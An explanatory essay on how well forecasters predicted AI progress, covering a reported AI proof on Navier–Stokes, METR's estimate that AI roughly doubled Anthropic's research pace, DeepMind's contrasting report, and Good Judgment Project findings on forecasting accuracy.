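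On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy".

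The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model all six remaining Millennium problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours.

Part of the controversy is about credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Buckmaster asked whether their drafts were in the training data. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models. The answer could change how much credit people give the AI for the discovery, but not how the LEAP question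 resolves, because substantial help from AI was enough to count.

A forecast of 10% by 2027 can be reasonable even though the event happened. The median of 2054 is harder to defend, because the breakthrough came 28 years earlier, in 2026, and OpenAI's models had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd, who had estimated a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027, calls his estimate "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast pure fantasy.

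### Cotra's forecast and the grading of *AI 2027*

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting specialist who placed third among AI Digest's 421 respondents, made a set of predictions on January 14, 2026, when the best model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time. This 50% time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 60% interval of about 15 to 40, because progress might have sped up recently.

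By early March 2026, Cotra had abandoned her forecast that AI models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so only one more doubling in ten months would have met her forecast. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

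The measurement was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR's test contained few tasks that long. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, so Cotra had evidence beyond that one estimate. Her title includes the word "again" because her earlier forecasts had also been too low. She had adjusted upward after those misses, but not by enough. Her new jump, from 24 to over 100 hours, may have been an overcorrection. Cotra doubted that METR could build tests long enough to measure such a time horizon, in which case nobody could score her new guess.

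The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published it in April 2025 as a detailed story, with checkable predictions, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July update raised this to about 75%.

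The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecast of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified for mid-2025 was clearly too high, as the actual score was 74.5%. The revenue forecast was too low. The story has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

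Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, although they published each one with its result. They meant the scenario to show a single likely path, and Lifland's own median date for human-level AI was around 2031, so grading the scenario as his forecast would make him look more overoptimistic than he was. A reader who had lengthened all its timelines by a third would have predicted the benchmarks better than the LEAP experts did.

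### Why forecasters were too slow

Several forecasters have tried to explain their errors. Todd mainly attributes his to expecting progress to fall back to an older trend. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra did something similar. Over a year, a time horizon of five hours grows to 20 hours if it doubles every six months, but to 40 hours if it doubles every four months.

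In the 2022 XPT forecasting tournament, some forecasters pointed to impressive recent progress in AI. Others replied that this argument relied too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

This explanation is closer to normalcy bias than the others, because the forecaster discounts fast progress for departing from the longer record. Doing so can also be statistically sound, because an unusually fast year often owes something to luck, and the next one is then usually slower. In early 2025 it was reasonable to expect such a slowdown, but it became less reasonable with each further year on the faster trend.

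Another explanation is that Todd had not realized a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2%, and its odds of solving a typical problem double every three months. After three months it will score about 4%. Someone who reads this as a gain of two points a quarter will expect 18% after two years, but by then the odds will have doubled eight times, from 1:49 to 256:49, which is a score of 84%. The score seems to barely move at first, then rises very fast, and slows again near 100%.

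Knowing about this curve does not always make forecasts more accurate. Some of AI Digest's respondents argued that SWE-Bench scores were on its steep part and would soon approach the maximum, and their median forecast was seven points too high.

Todd also thought that solving test problems with known answers might be very different from discovering something new. This was reasonable, because the writer of a test problem knows that a solution exists and roughly how long it should be, while nobody who has tried an open problem has solved it. The difference mattered less than he expected, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check each attempted proof. These results do not show how large the difference is in fields where checking an idea takes a long experiment.

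Epoch AI found more specific reasons for the 2025 misses. Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests because these would invite scrutiny. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had considered whether AI could invent a new kind of threat but gave too little thought to how much it could help a beginner with a known one.

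### Small effects on the economy

Forecasts of modest economic effects have been much more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds they were right. The boldest claims about work were wrong. For example, AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss the forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

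AI's economic effects can be small even though revenue beat nearly every forecast. An annualized $100 billion is an extraordinary sum for two young companies but only about 0.3% of US GDP. It could double again and still be hard to see in national statistics. Buyers may also gain far more from AI than they pay for it, which revenue figures would not capture.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as believers in rapid progress predict, but useful as fast as skeptics predict. Employment data support this view, but revenue data do not.

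The skeptics' correct forecasts on GDP are also weak evidence that they would foresee a large effect. Over any short period, a forecast of no large change in the economy will usually be right, whether or not the forecaster understands AI. In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual forecaster failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change on every question.

### Whether benchmark questions favor finding underestimation

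Much of this record consists of benchmark scores, so the choice of questions could be producing the result. People usually build a benchmark because current models fail at it, and then companies compete to raise their scores. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years. The answer to a question about the best score so far can also only go up, because a disappointing new model doesn't lower it.

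Scoring forecasts before their target dates also biases the results, because underestimates of progress can be identified sooner than overestimates. If experts predict a benchmark score of 33% for 2030 and a model reaches it in 2025, their forecast is already known to be too low. An overly optimistic forecast of 90% for 2030 can't be proved wrong until that year.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) offers the best evidence that forecasters' bias depends on the type of question. Prieto analyzed 69 resolved questions from a cash-prize contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. He found no bias in either direction across all the questions. However, the questions on computing power and publications were not ideal measures of AI progress.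 The computing questions mostly concerned supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the 69 questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

The question type cannot fully explain the forecasting errors. Forecasts of revenue, which is not a benchmark, were about half the true figure, even though forecasters set the deadline in advance. Nobody designed the Navier–Stokes problem to be within reach of the next few models. Benchmark forecasts can also be too high, as those for SWE-Bench were.

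Physical tasks are the main gap in the evidence. Most of the recent questions concern software, mathematics and money, where AI has been strongest. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander found in 2023 that none could. If the questions in those years had been mostly about robots, the results might well have suggested that experts expect too much of AI.

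## Measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research

AI can make researchers much faster without making AI itself improve much faster. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the same work now takes 64% of a week, and the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast overall. If the next experiment has to wait for chips to become available, the company gains even less.

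People use "speed-up" for different quantities. Labor uplift is how many times faster a researcher would have to work without AI to match the output reached with it. Acceleration is the current rate of AI capability progress divided by an earlier baseline rate. Because these quantities differ, two estimates from October 2026 could both be right. Staff at Anthropic said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the company's acceleration at about 2.

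### What workers report

The easiest way to measure a speed-up is to ask people. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked separately about speed and value. The distinction matters because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard adds little to the project, it would not have been worth a week of work.

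The median respondent reported a 3-fold gain in speed. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave median multipliers between 1.4 and 2. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

METR gave several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR found public output from only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew that earlier research had found people overestimating the help they got from AI, and may have corrected for this or overcorrected. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

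Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems, and companies can use them to reassure people as well as to impress them. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey did little to support it, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

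Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for this to be labor uplift, Anthropic would have to find AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings. The author thought this very unlikely. By October the average reported gain had reached 12-fold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

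### What experiments have found

METR distrusts such answers largely because of a randomized trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

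The slowdown has since disappeared because the tools have improved greatly. In a follow-up that began later in 2025, which METR (2026) reported in February, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was statistically significant. Both figures are probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make such comparisons harder to run.

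METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing two AI models. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

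That is a large gain for two models released about four months apart. But the pilot used a single task that can be scored with a clock, and such tasks suit AI unusually well. It also measured only the difference between the models, not how much Opus 4.6 had already sped people up compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed, the total speed-up on this task would be about 3.6-fold.

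### What companies count

AI companies can measure things that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its AI systems, but is "not there yet" on a system that could design its own successor without human help. Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions was above 90% and that each engineer had contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

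Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate labor uplift from an earlier count, in which Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, a standard economic formula implies that 8 times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. All the models Kwa tried gave an uplift above 2.

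Other METR staff disagreed with him, and his main assumption, that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, is doubtful. An AI system may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would write 100, and people ask for more code when producing it takes almost no effort. The same formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for the later count of 45, more than double the estimate from one quarter earlier. The two counts use slightly different baselines, but part of the increase probably reflects more code rather than more research.

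In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a more direct measure of automated AI research than a count of lines of code. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the estimate does not measure whether the work was better or faster than what people would have done.

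### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The rate at which models improve is a more direct measure of acceleration. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025, Epoch found that the best models had gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year since. AI was doing very little AI research in early 2024, so that speed-up must have had other causes, such as new methods for training models to reason. A faster trend is evidence of automated research only if the other explanations can be ruled out.

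Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

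Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

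The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well.

The range is so wide partly because capability has no natural unit. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of tasks one year, 60% the next and 80% the year after. Its yearly gain in score has doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points, but the model may have improved by the same amount in both years if many of the tasks are only slightly harder than the ones it could already solve. Anyone who calculates an acceleration has to make an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks.

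The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. METR also had scores for models Anthropic had not released, which made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

When METR included models from all developers, however, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep and the 1.9 estimate too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and would not affect the 1.9 estimate.

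METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher at Anthropic said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The company's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

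Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

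Readers cannot tell from the redactions whether the hidden evidence is weak or strong. METR saw that evidence and reached a conclusion, but reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust METR. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

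### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its own estimate in August 2026. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

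METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The August sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2, or that the company considered a higher figure plausible.

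The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it.

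METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Refining the estimate of 1.97 would not settle the question, because the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the average over a period that may have been slow for Anthropic. On the policy's baseline, the factor could be well below 2. The measurement's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is also too wide to show whether the factor is above or below a threshold of exactly 2.

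### From a twofold pace to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

The calculation starts with two sources of progress, more computing power for training and better software (algorithms that get more out of the same chips). If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the pace means going from two units a year to four. If training compute still contributes only one, software has to contribute three, which is three times its earlier rate. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable and widens this to 2 to 3, since AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

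Next, better software comes from both researchers and experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, in which economists raise each input to a power and multiply the results. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, then

software progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

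Finally, researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that a year of software progress at the old pace makes further progress 50% harder (an invented figure), and that hiring and new chips normally make up for this. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have used up an extra nine months of ideas, which makes progress 1.5^0.75, or about 1.36, times as hard, beyond what hiring and new chips make up for. To keep that pace, they need 2.5 × 1.36 = 3.4 times the combined input, which means about 11 times the labor. Cotra's rough estimate of the labor uplift is 10, which she calls very uncertain.

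The first step is hard to dispute if METR is right about the acceleration and about training compute. The second depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with chips. The table ignores the last step and assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress:

| Acceleration due to AI | Required speed-up of software progress | Labor uplift if labor has two thirds of the weight | Labor uplift if it has half | Labor uplift if it has one third |
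|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration in progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and across that range the formula gives a labor uplift of 2 to 125.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, but METR's confident finding was about compute for training. If Anthropic had also given its researchers 1.5 times as many chips for experiments as the old trend implied, a 2.5-fold speed-up of software progress would need about 4 times the labor instead of 6. AI can produce a similar effect by reducing the compute that experiments need, as participants in METR's pilot did when they sped up a training script.

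The last step is right about the direction, since nobody expects good ideas to become easier to find as people use them up. But the size of the effect is a guess, and a new line of research could supply easy ideas for a while.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because people in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the staff's figure would fall to between 6 and 8. Cotra's range includes those values, but it is wide enough to include almost any answer the staff could plausibly have given.

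A high uplift also requires AI to speed up nearly all of the work. If a tenth of a researcher's work still takes as long as it used to, the uplift cannot exceed 10, even if AI does everything else instantly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". An uplift of 10 would therefore require people to do those parts much faster with AI's help, or to make up for slow human judgment by trying many more ideas.

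### Forecasts for 2027

Anthropic could resolve part of the disagreement by publishing what it redacted, since whether its models improved twice as fast, and how much of that was due to AI, are questions about the past. Two people who had read the full report could still disagree about what the speed-up implies for 2027, because that requires extrapolation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, describes the same split at an earlier stage. Some observers saw AI's use in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

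The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. This is roughly the result if total acceleration is 1.9-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the version of their model with the fastest progress.

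Daniel Kokotajlo and the rest of his group now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

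The new dates come from several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

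Most of the predicted dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. If Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The earliest date is especially open to doubt because it comes from the small fraction of runs in which the old model matched the November 2026 speed-up, and those runs may have matched it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

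Other forecasters had been surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks that people who changed their minds a lot were probably right to, but should have done so sooner.

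Most of these forecasts also depend on whether each improvement in AI will make the next one come faster. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the research effort, and suppose the last doubling took 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the next one will take 15 months and progress will slow down, even with AI doing all the research. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models both the feedback from better AI researchers and the factors that counteract it.

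A year at twice the earlier pace cannot show which side will win, because AI was doing only part of the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organization.

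Anthropic's and DeepMind's results can both be right, since AI could have sped up one company and not the other. But AI wrote most of the code at both, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to acceleration. DeepMind's result also raises a question about METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of the others, or its index may exaggerate the change. Outside evaluators could check by applying the same analysis to both companies' internal models.

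In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report unless a lot changed within weeks or he was using a looser standard. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the index could have missed a change that was only beginning.

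### Whether institutions will set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In their view, a new capability matters only once people have turned it into products and organizations have learned to use them, and both steps are slower than research.

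Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously, without assuming it will end in superintelligence. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

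Someone could accept every figure in METR's assessment and still agree with them, because most of their argument is about what happens outside AI companies. Their argument is less reassuring about the companies themselves, which can use a new model before almost anyone else and whose staff have strong reasons to reorganize their work around it. A lab could therefore automate much of its research while hospitals and courts were still learning to use much older systems.

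On research itself, Kapoor and his coauthors disagree with the AI Futures Project about judgment. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Some of the newest evidence supports them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI for this study, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, progress continued along an exponential trend.

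It is hard to train AI to choose which experiments are worth running, because training works best when a computer can grade each attempt quickly, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. If this weakness lasts, human judgment will limit how far labor uplift can rise. The AI Futures Project's main extrapolation assumes that AI's research judgment will keep improving at its recent rate. People who agree that models were bad at designing tests in November 2026 can still disagree about how long that will last.

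## Which forecasting practices reduce which error

Most of the evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It randomly assigned most of its volunteers to different conditions, so it could test which practices helped.

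### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament and 199 questions. Some volunteers took a probability course of about 45 minutes. The course taught them to start from a reference class, average several estimates where they could, and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, and others joined online teams whose members shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

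The tournament doubled the usual Brier score, so that a forecast of 50% scored 0.5 and the worst possible score was 2. These are the second-year results for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained individuals | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
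| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training reduced error by 6% to 12% in each of the four years studied, even though it took less than an hour. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes (also called reference classes) was associated with significantly better scores. Thinking about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" made no detectable difference. But forecasters chose which principles to use, so the better ones may simply have used comparison classes more often.

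The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain because they were not randomly assigned. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, so their scores reflect effort and skilled teammates as well as talent. Luck cannot be the main reason, because lucky forecasters' scores would have worsened in the second year, and the superforecasters' scores did not.

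### Which error the tournament reduced

An overall score doesn't reveal whether a practice reduced misses or false alarms. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, reanalyzed the tournament's yes-or-no questions that lasted no more than 180 days, and reworded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. About 19% ended in change. The researchers then separated bias, meaning a consistent tendency to go too high or too low, from noise, meaning random variation unrelated to the outcome. Their estimates for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome imply these averages:

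| Group | Average probability given to change | Brier score (usual scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 38% | 0.21 |
| Trained individuals | 37% | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 32% | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | 21% | 0.08 |

Most volunteers expected far too much change, so improving in this tournament largely meant raising fewer false alarms. Someone who had answered 19% to every question would have scored about 0.15 and beaten the trained individuals. (Nobody knew that figure in advance, of course.)

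Training barely changed the bias. Nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Noise also causes false alarms when change is rare, because a random error has more room to push a low probability up than down. With the noise that Satopää and colleagues estimate for untrained individuals, a forecaster with no bias would still have given change an average probability of 26%. Teams did reduce bias, perhaps because the researchers had warned them about groupthink and told them to look for arguments against their own view. The superforecasters had almost no bias, and they also had much more information than the others, so they were not simply expecting nothing to happen.

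In the last ten days or so before a question closed, the forecasters' average forecast fell below the true frequency of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying to win first place. A forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance but enters 0.5% gains a little on nearly every question and loses heavily on a few. A technology expert who did the same with breakthroughs could have an excellent record until a breakthrough happened.

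One of the tournament's questions asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as quiet months passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the doubled scale, worse than untrained individuals at 1.31. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned about the same scores. The better forecasters' lower estimates helped them on most questions but worsened their scores on this one. Lowering the estimate was still correct, since less time remained for a killing, and one question is not enough to show that training did harm.

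### Small and frequent updates

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how 515 of the volunteers who worked alone revised their forecasts. The typical volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five and moved by 11. Among the 515, those who made frequent, small changes scored 0.292 on the doubled scale, and those who made rare, large ones scored 0.432. The first group was better at both calibration and discrimination.

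Forecasters would not have become more accurate by updating in smaller steps. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts, shrinking each change by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging it by 20% to 30% made them 0.3% better. Small changes were mostly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction. Frequent updaters started no better than other people but improved more over time. These results support making the first forecast carefully and reviewing it often. One forecaster quoted in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* reviews every forecast about once a week instead of waiting for news.

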